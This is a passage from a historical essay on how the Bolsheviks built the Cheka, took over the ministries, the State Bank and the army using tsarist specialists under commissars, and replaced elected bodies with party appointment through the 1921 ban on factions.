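The historians Werth and Petrov (2001) worked through archives that were closed when Leggett wrote. In *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953*, both separate office staff from troops. Petrov also counts the secret collaborators, whom the Cheka paid from secret funds.

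| Date | Office staff | Secret collaborators | Troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1917–18 | About 40 | No figure | A few attached units |
| Early 1921 | 90,000 (Werth) | 60,000 (Petrov) | No figure |
| End of 1921 to early 1922 | 90,000 (both) | About 30,000 (Petrov) | 126,300 (Werth) |
| February–April 1922 | 60,000 in February (Petrov); 76,000 in April (Werth) | No figure | No figure |
| November 1923 | 33,152 (Petrov) | 12,900 (Petrov) | 74,800 (Petrov) |

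The Cheka's office staff and troops in the winter of 1921–22 add up to about 216,000, which is probably where writers got the figure of 200,000 "members". More than half were soldiers who guarded borders, escorted prisoners or garrisoned the interior. But the office staff alone outnumbered the Bolshevik party as Sverdlov counted it in April 1917.

The two historians disagree about how fast the organisation shrank in 1922, when it became the GPU (later the OGPU). Werth also warns that its managers counted secret collaborators or left them out depending on what they wanted to prove. In 1924, while fighting a budget cut, Dzerzhinsky told the party leadership that his troops had fallen from 126,000 to about 13,000, but only the first number included border guards and escort troops.

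### From report to execution

The Cheka needed so many people because its work had several steps, and each made different demands.

| Step | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Gathering reports | Informers in homes, workplaces and the army, and clerks to file what they sent |
| Choosing suspects | Lists of names, and a rule for deciding whom to suspect |
| Arrest | A correct address, and armed men willing to enter it |
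| Interrogation | Investigators able to check a story against other evidence |
| Sentence | Officials with the authority to decide |
| Execution | People prepared to kill prisoners |
| Guarding | Large numbers of soldiers for prisons, camps and transports |

The paid collaborators supplied some of the reports, and local commissions also recruited communists as informers. An informer could use a report to settle a private quarrel, or invent a plot to earn his pay, and the secrecy that protected him made his story hard to check.

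Lenin wanted to choose suspects by class. In December 1917 he sent Dzerzhinsky a draft decree. Alpha History reproduces it and treats it as a basis for the Cheka, although it was only a proposal. Anyone with an income of 500 roubles a month or more, and every employee of a bank, company or public institution, would have had three days to submit three signed copies of a statement giving their address, income and occupation. A committee in each apartment building would have countersigned the statement, kept one copy, and sent the others to the city and the interior ministry. A false statement could have led to a year in prison. The scheme would have given the police a register of people who were suspect because of their class, not because of anything they had done.

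The habit of suspecting whole groups lasted into the mid-1920s. In a complaint that Werth quotes, Nikolai Krylenko, by then a leading justice official, found that the OGPU had sentenced 14,104 people between January 1924 and April 1925. It had convicted 3,181 of them, nearly a quarter, solely because they belonged to a "socially alien class".

Software could have taken over the Cheka's registers and reports more easily than the rest of its work, but sorting names faster would also have led the Cheka to suspect more people on the same grounds.

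A lack of skill led to mistakes in the Cheka's arrests and interrogations. Even the account on Neodemocracy, which calls the Cheka's struggle heroic, says that it arrested some innocent people, that searches sometimes broke the rules, especially in the provinces, and that some investigations took too long. It attributes these failures partly to a shortage of experienced staff. Brutality was a separate problem, and in early 1919 even Soviet newspapers reported torture by local commissions.

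Sentencing required the least labour because the Cheka removed most of the steps that make a trial slow. According to the Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine, from July 1920 panels of a commission's chairman and two members passed death sentences in Ukraine without consulting any other body. Krylenko described a similar OGPU session on 27 April 1925, which dealt with 110 cases in four hours, or about two minutes each, and sentenced 16 people to death. That was too little time to examine the evidence properly, so a mistake by an informer or an interrogator would usually have affected the sentence.

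The Bolshevik Victor Serge later called the creation of the Chekas one of the leadership's gravest errors. He argued that open tribunals with a right of defence would have been just as effective and much less corrupt. Dzerzhinsky, however, wrote in 1925 that public trials of monarchists would only encourage their supporters abroad and help them raise money. That might have justified closing a courtroom to the press, but it didn't justify denying the accused a proper hearing.

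The Cheka needed executioners who would kill repeatedly, and many of them drank heavily or broke down. It needed far more guards, though most of them did not have to be good soldiers. In August 1919 the Yekaterinburg Cheka asked for 600 troops, 200 to stay in the city and the rest to cover industrial areas. Pygmy Wars' *Internal Security Troops*, a wargaming page and so a weak source, adds that provincial commissions mostly borrowed ordinary Red Army men as guards and escorts. These soldiers often sympathised with rebellious peasants, so the Cheka preferred foreigners for use against the peasants, especially men who spoke little Russian.

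### The Left SR rising

The most dangerous disloyalty came from inside the Cheka. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries, who joined the Bolsheviks in government in December 1917, had tried to restrain the new police. Their commissar of justice, Isaac Steinberg, wanted to bring it under his ministry. When he failed, his party asked for places in the Cheka instead. In January 1918 several of its members joined the previously all-Bolshevik governing board, the Collegium. One of them, Viacheslav Aleksandrovich, became Dzerzhinsky's deputy.

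In March the Left SRs resigned from Sovnarkom in protest at the peace treaty with Germany, but Siegelbaum notes that their members stayed on in the Cheka's Collegium. For almost four months, the Cheka's deputy head belonged to a party that wanted to wreck the peace, the government's most important policy.

On 6 July Yakov Blumkin, a Left SR who worked for the Cheka, used Cheka papers to enter the German embassy in Moscow and killed the ambassador, Count Mirbach. His party hoped Germany would respond by going back to war. Dzerzhinsky went to find Blumkin at the headquarters of one of the Cheka's own armed detachments, whose commander, Dmitri Popov, was also a Left SR. Popov's men took Dzerzhinsky prisoner. Latvian riflemen loyal to the government defeated them the next day. The Cheka shot Aleksandrovich, who had been closely involved.

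Historians still argue about whether the Left SRs meant to take power or only to restart the war. Unlike Malinovsky, who had hidden his work for the tsar's police, Aleksandrovich and Popov were openly Left SRs, and Sovnarkom had the right to approve members of the Collegium. The Bolsheviks had wrongly assumed that men who worked with them against common enemies would go on obeying them after the alliance broke down.

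The Cheka's authority also helped the plotters, since Blumkin got into the embassy as its representative. The government survived because armed men outside the Cheka were still willing to fight for it. If the Cheka had been its only reliable force, the capture of Dzerzhinsky might have been decisive.

### Recruitment after July 1918

Dzerzhinsky gave up his post for several weeks, and his Bolshevik deputy Yakov Peters ran the Cheka until 22 August. The Left SRs lost their places, and the leadership became solidly Bolshevik again. Siegelbaum names Latsis, Peters, Uritsky, Jozef Unshlikht and Viacheslav Menzhinsky as Dzerzhinsky's loyal assistants from then on.

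At lower levels, the party tried to fill the commissions with its own members. *Tomsk Branch Office of the Cheka-GPU* (Guzarov, 2016) describes how the Cheka in Tomsk, in Siberia, found staff by mobilising communists from central Russia and the local area. Outsiders had fewer local friends to protect but knew less about the people they were investigating. Party leaders repeatedly demanded an all-communist Cheka but never fully got one, because the organisation was growing faster than the supply of reliable members with the right skills.

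Many recruits came from minorities that the tsarist state had held back. In May 1924 the central office had 2,402 people, of whom 69.5 percent were Russian, 8.6 percent Latvian, 8.5 percent Jewish and 3.7 percent Polish. Petrov explains that the new regime had opened careers to people from these minorities, who often identified strongly with it. Siegelbaum writes that their presence fed antisemitism among the government's enemies.

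The police force selected for loyalty was poorly educated. Petrov finds that as late as July 1935, 74.6 percent of the security service's 23,188 operational staff had only elementary schooling. Loyalty also did not protect the people who had shown it. Of the five assistants Siegelbaum names, Latsis, Peters and Unshlikht were arrested by the service they had helped to build and died in Stalin's purges of 1937–38. Of the other two, Uritsky was assassinated in 1918 and Menzhinsky died of heart disease in 1934.

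## How the Bolsheviks took over the ministries and the army

The Bolsheviks had very few people who knew how to run a ministry, a bank or an army. The Cheka could arrest officials who refused to work, but the party still needed someone to do their jobs. Lenin had expected this to be a small problem, but it occupied much of his government's first winter. The party solved it mainly by keeping people it had meant to get rid of and putting its own members over them.

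### What Lenin expected

While in hiding in the late summer of 1917, Lenin argued in *The State and Revolution* that capitalism had reduced most of the state's work to "registration, filing, and checking". He thought any literate person could do this work for an ordinary workman's wage. His model was the postal service. He wanted workers to smash the old bureaucratic machine at once and replace its officials with people they elected and could recall at any time, though he called it utopian to abolish all bureaucracy immediately.

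Lenin made an exception for trained specialists in a parenthesis. He wrote that engineers and agronomists obeyed the capitalists today and would work even better tomorrow under the armed workers, but he did not say what would happen if they refused.

Lenin (1917) went into more detail in *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?*, a pamphlet he finished on 1 October in reply to a newspaper that doubted whether workers could operate the state. He wrote that 130,000 landowners had governed 150 million people since 1905, so 240,000 Bolsheviks could surely do the same. There was about one landowner for every 1,150 people, and there would be one Bolshevik for every 625. The party total was the inflated one from the summer congress. More importantly, the landowners had relied on ministries, police and an army to govern Russia for them.

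Lenin also expected people outside the party to help run the state. He counted about a million Bolshevik voters as a ready-made "state apparatus" and thought that bringing the poor into administration would make it ten or twenty times larger. As an example, he imagined a squad of 15 people moving a poor family into a rich man's flat. The squad includes sailors, soldiers, servants and a student who writes out the order, but perhaps only one party member. Lenin wrote that a cook could not run the state immediately, but that workers should start training for it at once. People often misquote him as saying that any cook could run the state.

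Lenin was almost as confident about running the banks as he was about simple jobs that untrained people could do, such as moving a family. He wanted to destroy the army, police and bureaucracy but keep the state's bookkeeping apparatus, by which he meant the banks, the big business cartels and the post. A single State Bank with branches everywhere would be "as much as nine-tenths of the socialist apparatus". He thought the government could take over its staff by decree, because most of them lived much as workers did.

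Lenin expected company directors, large shareholders and senior officials to resist. He estimated that there were at most several thousand capitalists, and proposed to surround each with "ten or even a hundred" supervisors. Assigning a hundred supervisors to each of 3,000 capitalists would have taken 300,000 people. That was more than the whole party by his own count, so most of the supervisors would have had to come from trade unions and soviets.

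Lenin also wanted to put the resisters to work, and he thought controlling their food would work better than the guillotine, which broke only active resistance. To get a bread ration, the rich would regularly need a union certificate showing that they were working conscientiously. Specialists would earn more than workers for the time being, which was already a retreat from the workman's wage he had proposed for them in *The State and Revolution*. This text came much closer than *The State and Revolution* to what the party did.

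### A government without staff

The Congress of Soviets approved a new government, Sovnarkom, in the early hours of 27 October. Lenin was its chairman, with 14 people's commissars under him. Their commissariats were to replace the old ministries. The railway post stayed vacant because the railway union would not support the government.

Some commissariats hardly existed. Pestkovskii (1922), in *New Director of the State Bank*, recalls looking for a job at Smolny and finding Viacheslav Menzhinsky on a sofa, under a sign that read "The People's Commissariat of Finance". When Pestkovskii mentioned that he had studied finance at the University of London, Menzhinsky declared that Pestkovskii would be director of the State Bank. Pestkovskii may have embellished the story in the five years before he published it, but it fits what other Bolsheviks found when they tried to take up their posts.

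Trotsky, the new commissar for foreign affairs, introduced himself to the Foreign Ministry's officials on 27 October. According to Delo Naroda's *Strike of State Employees* (1917), they laughed, and when he told them to go back to work, they went home. The Socialist Revolutionaries, who owned the newspaper, had every reason to welcome his embarrassment. The newspaper also reported that employees at the ministries of agriculture, education, food and finance refused to work for anything but a legal or national government.

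The historian Anne O'Donnell finds in *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State* (2017) that most offices joined the strike in some way. About 70,000 people had worked for the state in Petrograd before the war, but nobody knows how many took part, because the Bolsheviks never counted the strikers. Many of them had welcomed the February Revolution, but they regarded the October seizure as illegal and objected to the promised peace with Germany. Their unions supported them from strike funds.

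The Bolsheviks typically sent five or six people, with some armed men, to take over a ministry that employed thousands. By then the staff had often taken away safe keys, bank account numbers, files and the ciphers for decoding messages. The delegation could easily occupy the building but had no way of knowing what work was supposed to be done there.

### The railway union

The railway workers could do more damage than any ministry, since they could stop food and troops from reaching the capital. Their union's national executive refused to take orders from the MRC. It also considered a strike against the Bolsheviks, but Delo Naroda reported on 28 October that it had dropped the idea because of the effect on food supplies.

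The next day the executive threatened a strike after all, unless the socialist parties stopped fighting each other and formed a government together. The timing was awkward for Lenin because Kerensky was returning with Cossacks under General Krasnov and the battle for Moscow was undecided. Kamenev led the Bolshevik side in the coalition talks, where some other parties wanted a government without Lenin or Trotsky.

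Lenin's position improved within days. Krasnov's advance failed on 30 October, and the Bolsheviks won in Moscow on 2 November. The Bolshevik commander Antonov-Ovseenko (1923) gives much of the credit for Krasnov's defeat to about 15,000 sailors and Red Guards, but he admits that the Red Guards did not know how to fight in open country and that the garrison was hard to manage without commanders. Major Muraviev, the new head of the Petrograd military district, helped by winning over some officers.

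Once the military danger had passed, Lenin opposed further concessions. Kamenev, Zinoviev and three others resigned from the Central Committee in protest on 4 November, and several commissars left the government. The railway union never carried out its threat to strike. A strike would have hurt hungry workers before it hurt Lenin, and many of the union's own members supported the Bolsheviks. In December the Bolsheviks formed a coalition with the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, which was far narrower than the one the union had wanted. Pro-Bolshevik railwaymen set up a rival executive in January 1918, and the government dealt with it instead of the union's leaders.

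### The keys to the State Bank

Marxists had long blamed the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held Paris for two months in 1871, for not seizing the French national bank. Lenin was determined not to repeat the mistake. But after sailors occupied the State Bank, its employees went on strike, and some 7,000 employees of private banks joined them the next day. The Bolsheviks threatened to arrest them all if the banks did not reopen by 31 October. O'Donnell writes that the banks then opened for exactly one hour.

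Sovnarkom wanted ten million roubles. The bank's manager, Shipov, answered that the rules allowed such a payment only on a special order from the Treasury. The Finance Ministry's staff were on strike as well, so there was little chance that anyone would issue the order.

*How We Got Control of the State Bank* (Obolenskii-Osinskii 1918), written by the man who replaced Shipov, is the main account of what followed. Soldiers and sailors first marched to the bank with a brass band, probably on 7 November. O'Donnell says Trotsky led them, but Obolenskii-Osinskii, who was better placed to know, names Menzhinsky and Muraviev. The march frightened the bank's messengers and guards, who had supported the new government but now expected looting. The Bolsheviks withdrew the troops to avoid losing their support too.

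On about 11 November the Bolsheviks tried to use a decree to make the bank pay without a Treasury order, as some of the bank's senior officials had suggested. But when Menzhinsky and Obolenskii-Osinskii arrived with the document, two of Shipov's assistants who had recommended the plan the day before refused to carry it out. Both lost their jobs that day, and the next morning all but four or five of the officials were on strike.

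The new managers had read about banking, and one, Piatakov, was a specialist in its theory, but none knew how this bank worked or even how many vaults it had. Some accountants had come to work, so the managers asked each what he did. They also borrowed bookkeepers from workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards. On the second day of the strike, sailors brought in three men who held the keys and seals of the main cash office. The three refused to return to work but surrendered the keys under threat of arrest.

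That evening someone emptied the keys onto a table in front of Lenin, who replied that he wanted money. He had to wait several more days for it. The accountants thought of the bank as a public service, like the water supply. The managers feared that the accountants would walk out if they saw what looked like a robbery, so they put the government's decree in the cash box, as they would have with a Treasury order, and took out five million roubles. They had trouble persuading the cashier to enter the sum in the ledger. The accountants were still muttering when two dozen armed soldiers lined up along the table.

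Afterwards the managers calmed the accountants by inviting them to elect two cashiers, who would go to Smolny and oversee how the government spent the money. The Bolsheviks could have taken the cash by force weeks earlier, but they also needed the bank to open the next day, which required its staff to accept the payment as more or less proper.

Lenin's forecast of who would resist was only partly right. Obolenskii-Osinskii found the bank's messengers and caretakers friendly. But he also says that before the strike some senior officials were fairly conciliatory, while the junior clerks, who earned modest salaries, were "absolutely irreconcilable".

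### Why the strikers came back

Some offices held out for a month and others for two. The longest strike, by bankers in the former Ministry of Finance, lasted until mid-March 1918. The Cheka's arrests helped end it, but the strike funds also ran out and the strikers needed an income.

The government then nationalised the banks and much of industry and banned private trade, so an accountant who did not want to work for the Bolsheviks had almost nobody else to work for. One striker, quoted by O'Donnell, wrote that by the summer of 1918 there was "no field of action for me except in the service of the state". Lenin had planned to control specialists through the bread ration, and nationalisation gave the state control over nearly every salary as well.

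Couriers and janitors had never joined the strike, and although many could not read, they could tell the new commissars where their bosses lived. The strike also created vacancies. The first officials to return to the Credit Chancellery, the most powerful office in the old Finance Ministry, were mostly junior. They and newcomers from the provinces had a chance of promotion that the old service might never have given them. A decree abolishing the tsarist civil ranks, which Project1917 lists under 24 November in the Western calendar (11 November Old Style), removed the formal ranking that had held such people back.

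O'Donnell argues that the strike helped the Bolsheviks by pushing them to build new bodies. Officials of a Moscow bank branch later wondered whether, without it, the government would only have adapted the top of the old system instead of rebuilding the banks from the bottom up. They were guessing in hindsight, and the party was so hostile to private banking that it would have made drastic changes anyway. The new organisations also took in many of the old employees. Judging by counts of the commissariats' central staff, more than half had worked in administration before October.

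### Tsarist officers in the Red Army

The army went through the same change, but Bolsheviks argued about it more openly. A military congress in December 1917 resolved to form a socialist army of volunteers. Nikolai Podvoisky, one of the military commissars, expected 300,000 Moscow workers to join in February 1918. About 20,000 did, and 6,000 joined in Petrograd, according to *The Red Army and Mass Mobilization during the Russian Civil War 1918-1920* (Figes, 1990).

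Figes reports that only 34,000 of the 306,000 volunteers registered on 10 May 1918 came from the Red Guards, and thinks workers were probably a minority. In a survey that autumn, 70 percent of volunteers had served in the old army. These figures are hard to reconcile with Cliff's description of the nearly 200,000 men of April 1918 as almost entirely urban workers. Some volunteers enlisted for a gun and a uniform, deserted, sold them and enlisted again. Units elected their commanders and sometimes voted on whether to attack, and a few planned operations with a school geography map. Disciplined Czech and Cossack troops defeated them in May and June.

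Trotsky, who had become war commissar in March, responded by introducing conscription and bringing in tsarist officers. He ended the election of commanders, which he called "politically purposeless and technically inexpedient" in a speech reproduced on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. To avoid offending party members, the army called the officers "military specialists".

| Measure | Figure | Source |
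|---|---|---|
| Former officers within a few weeks | More than 8,000 | Weapons and Warfare |
| Former officers by the end of 1918 | 30,000 | Weapons and Warfare |
| Share of front commanders | 85% | Kavtaradze |
| Share of army commanders | 82% | Kavtaradze |
| Share of divisional commanders | 70% | Kavtaradze |
| Share of divisional staff officers | Over 50% | Kavtaradze |

The percentages cover the whole civil war and come from the historian Aleksandr Kavtaradze, as given in Pygmy Wars' *Commanders in the Red Army*. WorldHistory.us, a popular history site, gives a total of 48,000 former officers and four times as many former non-commissioned officers. That is plausible as a later figure, though the site is a weak source. By any of these figures, former tsarist officers led most of the Red Army's large formations.

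Trotsky explained that each of the army's leading institutions consisted of one specialist and two political commissars. The specialist planned and commanded, but a commissar had to countersign his orders, much as the MRC had demanded of General Polkovnikov in October. By signing, the commissar confirmed that he saw no treason in an order. He did not have to judge whether the tactics were good, so a metalworker with no military training could supervise a general.

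The officers had several reasons to accept these terms. Pygmy Wars mentions thousands who enlisted in early 1918 to defend Russia against Germany. The army offered pay and rations when food was scarce. It also used threats. In September 1918 Trotsky ordered the arrest of the families of officers who changed sides.

Many Bolsheviks hated the arrangement. A group known as the Military Opposition wanted a smaller, purely working-class army and distrusted both the officers and the peasant conscripts. *Army subversion in the Civil War and the 1920s (2016)* notes that Stalin was among those who distrusted the officers, and that delegates voiced fears of treachery at the Eighth Party Congress in March 1919. They had some reason to worry, but the Bolsheviks had nowhere else to find people who could command a division, and Lenin backed Trotsky.

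Trotsky compared the change with one in industry, where single managers were replacing committees of workers. Figes treats the army as a model for the rest of the Soviet system. In both the ministries and the army, the party had too few skilled people to replace the state's staff, so it supervised them instead. Countersigning work takes far less time and knowledge than doing it, so a few thousand trusted people could control organisations that employed many times that number. The landowners in Lenin's pamphlet had ruled Russia in a similar way.

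### Where supervision failed

A commissar could stop an order he disliked, but he often could not tell whether a bad result came from treason, incompetence or a shortage of boots. Civilian offices had much the same problem. Shipov's assistants had recommended a plan and then refused to carry it out, and nobody at the bank had known enough to foresee this. The party tended to assume sabotage. O'Donnell writes that it never declared the civil servants' sabotage over, even after most strikers had returned, and that the search for it kept the Cheka busy for decades.

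Supervision also depended on having reliable troops nearby. Muraviev, who had helped defeat Krasnov and led the march on the bank, commanded the Eastern Front by the summer of 1918. Commissars did not stop him when he turned against the government on 10 July, days after the Left Socialist Revolutionary rising in Moscow, and occupied the city of Simbirsk. Local Bolsheviks won over some of his soldiers, and he died the next day when they tried to arrest him.

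The case of N. N. Stogov, who headed the army's general staff in 1918, is less clear. He later joined the Whites, the main anti-Bolshevik armies, as did more than a dozen other former General Staff officers. But there is no good evidence that he was a White agent while he served the Bolsheviks. They arrested him twice in less than two years, and his career had stalled. The party's suspicion may have helped drive him out.

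The commissars had the least control over the ordinary soldiers. By the autumn of 1920 the Red Army had five million men, about three-quarters of them peasants. Even if every Bolshevik of October 1917 had joined it, each would have had about 14 soldiers to watch. Figes describes a vicious circle in which the army grew faster than the economy could supply it, and hungry, badly equipped men deserted. The army replaced them with hastily conscripted peasants, who were the most likely to desert. Soviet counts put the number of deserters and men who never reported for duty at well over a million in 1919 alone.

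The Whites had the same trouble once they began to conscript peasants, and Figes thinks the Bolsheviks won because they mobilised the peasants more successfully. He quotes the sociologist Teodor Shanin, who pointed out that party members and monarchist officers were each a minority in their own armies. Both sides depended on how much the peasants would give willingly and how much effort it took to extract the rest.

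## How the party apparatus displaced elected bodies

In 1917 the Bolsheviks had promised government by elected soviets, to be followed by an elected Constituent Assembly. The commissars who supervised generals and bankers were party members, and by 1921 party offices were appointing people to many important posts, including some that were still officially elective.

### The Constituent Assembly

The Constituent Assembly was supposed to give Russia a constitution. As Rabinowitch notes, the Bolshevik programme of 1917 called for the soviets to hold power only until it met, and Lenin's government let the election go ahead. The election began on 12 November, less than three weeks after the rising, and about 46 million people voted. Published totals differ because some districts' returns are incomplete, but the Socialist Revolutionaries clearly came first.

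| Party | Share of votes | Seats (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Revolutionaries | 37.6% | 324 |
| Bolsheviks | 23.3% | 183 |
| Ukrainian Socialist Revolutionaries | 12.7% | 110 |
| Kadets | 4.6% | 16 |
| Mensheviks | 3.0% | 18 |
| Others | 18.8% | 116 |

The Bolsheviks had won 10.7 million votes, or dozens for every party member. They did best in Petrograd, in Moscow and among the troops nearest the two cities, which helped them keep power more than votes in distant villages would have.

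Lenin objected that the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their candidate lists before their left wing broke away, so peasants could not vote separately for the wing that supported his government. The complaint was fair, but it does not make the result a victory for him. To reach a majority of 384 seats, the Bolsheviks would have needed 201 allies, a number equal to 62 percent of the deputies elected for the main Socialist Revolutionary party.

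On 5 January 1918, soldiers fired on a crowd marching in support of the Constituent Assembly. The assembly opened that afternoon in the Tauride Palace, with armed men loyal to the government watching. The majority would not endorse the new government's programme, and the Bolshevik deputies walked out. At about five the next morning, the commander of the guard told the remaining deputies to leave because his men were tired. The soviets' Central Executive Committee then dissolved the assembly, and on 10 January a new Congress of Soviets met in its place. The assembly had no troops, and most of the garrison stayed out of the dispute, as it had in October.

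### Rival parties and the soviets

The Bolsheviks now based their claim to authority on the soviets alone. In the spring of 1918, as food ran short and factories closed, they also lost soviet elections to the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries in a number of provincial towns. Local Bolsheviks dissolved several of these soviets.

On 14 June the Central Executive Committee, which the Bolsheviks controlled, expelled the Mensheviks and the right-wing Socialist Revolutionaries. It expelled the Left Socialist Revolutionaries after their rising in July. Its few later sessions were largely ceremonial, and many historians date one-party rule from that month. The Mensheviks kept some seats in local soviets for a few more years, but they had no way to replace the government.

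The soviets kept meeting, but the party controlled them from inside. In March 1919, the party's Eighth Congress ordered members in every soviet body to form a "fraction", a group that followed the instructions of the corresponding party committee. The committee decided a question first, and the fraction then voted for that decision as a bloc. In a resolution translated in *Resolutions and decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (McNeal and Gregor, 1974), the congress set the goal of "undivided political supremacy in the soviets". It also warned that the party should direct the soviets' work without replacing them. That distinction was hard to maintain when the same people sat in both party and soviet bodies, and in 1921 Lenin told the Tenth Congress that the party and soviet leaderships had merged and would stay merged.

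Some Bolsheviks tried to give the soviets back their authority. At a party conference in December 1919, Timofei Sapronov complained that the Central Executive Committee was unrepresentative and that local soviet executives had no real power. His resolution defeated the official one, and the national Congress of Soviets accepted most of it a few days later. But the leaders who had opposed the resolution were responsible for carrying it out, and according to McNeal and Gregor, they never did.

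### The Politburo, Orgburo and Secretariat

For more than a year after October, the party had almost no central apparatus. Archontology's *USSR*, an online reference on office-holders, dates the first Secretariat to August 1917 and describes its duties as purely technical. In practice, Sverdlov and his aide Elena Stasova ran it, handling correspondence with the regions. Lenin and Sverdlov made most of the important decisions themselves and consulted a few others when they felt the need. In 1919 Lenin admitted a critic's charge that the Central Committee had practically stopped functioning.

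Sverdlov died in March 1919, just before the Eighth Congress. The congress divided the leadership's work among the following bodies:

- **The Central Committee**, with 19 members and 8 candidates, was to meet at least twice a month and settle important questions that could wait.
- **The Politburo**, five of its members, was to decide urgent questions.
- **The Orgburo**, also five members, was to direct organisational work and meet at least three times a week.
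- **The Secretariat**, with one responsible secretary and five technical secretaries, was to run the departments that carried out decisions.

The smaller bodies were supposed to report to the full Central Committee every two weeks. McNeal and Gregor counted how often each actually met.

| Period | Central Committee | Politburo | Orgburo |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 1919 | 6 | 29 | 110 |
| December 1919–September 1920 | 9 | 64 | 77 |
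| September 1920–March 1921 | 24 | 26 | 47 |
| May–August 1921 | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| September–December 1921 | 5 | 44 | 63 |

In 1919 the Orgburo met about as often as the congress had required, while the Central Committee held only about a third of its scheduled sessions. Meeting counts are a rough guide to power, but they suggest who was available to make decisions. The Central Committee's decline was not steady, since it revived in the winter of 1920–21.

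Lower officials soon learned to pass decisions upwards. In 1922 Lenin complained that the Politburo had been asked to decide whether to buy tinned meat from a French exporter. The Secretariat grew from about 30 staff in 1919 to 600 in 1921 and 767 by 1925. Across the country, the party had one full-time official for every 22 members in 1924, which implies between 16,000 and 21,000 officials, depending on whether the count of members included candidates.

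### How a post was filled

The Eighth Congress gave the Central Committee authority over "the entire question of the distribution of party workers" and told it to move people regularly between regions and types of work. Provincial committees were to assign members within their own areas. A Registration and Distribution Department kept records of the party's leading officials and assigned them to posts.

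Higher party bodies usually presented their appointments as recommendations. Siegelbaum explains in *Communist Party Building* that a committee's secretary got his post through a "recommendation" from the level above, and that the method spread to other important party and state jobs. A party conference in September 1920 had asked the Central Committee to recommend people for elective posts and appoint them only in exceptional cases. But members had to carry out a higher body's decision before they could appeal it, so a local committee could not easily turn down a recommendation.

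At the metalworkers' union congress in May 1921, the union's communist fraction nominated leadership candidates mostly from the former Workers' Opposition, a party group that wanted the trade unions to run industry. The party's Central Committee objected that the list was "one-sided" and used its right under the party rules to overrule the fraction and appoint its own nominees. Party discipline then required communists in the union to follow the new leaders. Vyacheslav Molotov, a party secretary, told the next party congress that such interventions were no longer necessary.

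Ordinary metalworkers had little influence at any stage. Only about 500,000 of Russia's seven million trade unionists were Communists, but the real contest to lead the metalworkers' union was among Communists, and party headquarters settled it.

Transfers could also remove critics. In 1920, delegates complained that the leadership was using Ukraine as a place of exile for its opponents. The party conference later that year forbade reprisals against members for their opinions, and Zinoviev promised great freedom of criticism. Alexandra Kollontai, a leader of the Workers' Opposition, asked whether this would be the freedom to eat peaches in a warm climate. It is hard to tell how many transfers were punishments, because the party did need experienced people in Ukraine.

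Control of appointments eventually extended to the congresses that were supposed to control the leadership. Before the Eleventh Congress, in 1922, the party committee of Samara province, a stronghold of the Workers' Opposition, picked about fifty delegates itself instead of letting a local conference elect them. The congress then allowed other provincial committees to do the same with the Central Committee's permission, and new rules that August required a higher party body to confirm each provincial secretary. The centre thus approved the secretaries who influenced the choice of delegates, and those delegates elected the Central Committee.

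In 1923, the party drew up its first formal lists of posts that required its approval, several years after it began approving appointments. Russians called such a list, and later the people on it, the *nomenklatura*.

### Growth and purges

The party was assigning members whom its leaders knew less and less well. Its size after October is as uncertain as before it.

| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
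| October 1917 | 250,000–300,000 | Siegelbaum |
| January 1918 | 115,000 | McNeal and Gregor |
| August 1919 | At most 150,000 | Siegelbaum |
| January 1920 | 430,000 | Siegelbaum |
| March 1920 | As many as 600,000 | Siegelbaum |
| March 1921 | 730,000 | McNeal and Gregor |
| Early 1922 | 528,300 | McNeal and Gregor |

The figure for January 1918 comes from a Soviet encyclopaedia that McNeal and Gregor themselves call unreliable. It would mean the party lost more than half its members in ten weeks, which is unlikely. The fall in membership by August 1919 is better supported. Siegelbaum attributes it to deaths at the front, disillusionment and a purge in the spring of 1919. A purge at that time meant removal from the party. Every member had to register again, with extra checks for those who joined after October 1917, and the party removed deserters and people who did no work for it.

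Membership then grew almost fivefold by March 1921. Belonging to the ruling party had become useful, and its leaders worried about careerists. From December 1919, workers and peasants had to spend at least two months as candidate members, and everyone else at least six. Each candidate also needed recommendations from two people who had been members for at least six months. But the 1920 conference heard that careerists with two or three recommendations got in without further questions, while workers who had not collected any stayed out.

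The Tenth Congress announced a larger purge in 1921, which expelled more than 200,000 people. Many of them were probably workers, although McNeal and Gregor write that almost all were peasants, office workers and others outside the working class. By their own percentages, workers made up 41 percent of 730,000 members before the purge and 44.4 percent of 528,300 afterwards. That is a drop of about 65,000 workers, some of whom may have died or resigned. The percentages refer to social origin, so a former lathe operator who had spent three years in an office job still counted as a worker.

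### Kronstadt and the ban on factions

In late February 1921 workers in Petrograd went on strike over food and fuel. Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the Bolsheviks' keenest supporters, sent people to find out why. The sailors then demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and an end to the seizure of grain. By early March they were in open revolt.

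The Tenth Party Congress opened on 8 March, while the revolt was under way. Lenin blamed the revolt on a coalition of the government's enemies, from anarchists to tsarist generals. It did give those enemies hope, but the sailors' main demand was close to the slogan with which the Bolsheviks had come to power. Troops took the base in a final assault across the ice on 17–18 March.

The party was also divided over the trade unions. For the first and last time, the party had officially allowed delegates to the congress to stand for election on rival platforms. Trotsky and Nikolai Bukharin wanted to merge the unions with the state, the Workers' Opposition wanted them to be independent, and Lenin took a position in between. His supporters won easily. A second opposition group, the Democratic Centralists, campaigned for local party organisations to have autonomy and against appointments from above.

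On the last day Lenin introduced a resolution "On Party Unity", which had not been on the agenda. It dissolved every group with its own platform and threatened anyone who disobeyed with immediate expulsion. A secret clause, published only in 1924, extended the threat to the leaders. A joint meeting of the Central Committee and the Control Commission, which was set up in 1920 to hear complaints against officials, could expel a member of either body by a two-thirds vote.

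The resolution passed by 400 votes to 25. Almost 300 delegates, about 200 of them with a vote, had left to help put down the revolt, apparently including more than half of the two opposition groups. Their absence did not decide the result, because the opposition had received 92 votes earlier in the congress, and if all 92 had opposed the ban, it would still have passed by more than four to one.

Members could still criticise the leadership as individuals, and the resolution promised them discussion papers for this purpose, but they could no longer organise in advance to find out who agreed with them. In October 1917, regiments had gained confidence from one another's public votes. The ban prevented the opposition within the party from gaining confidence in the same way.

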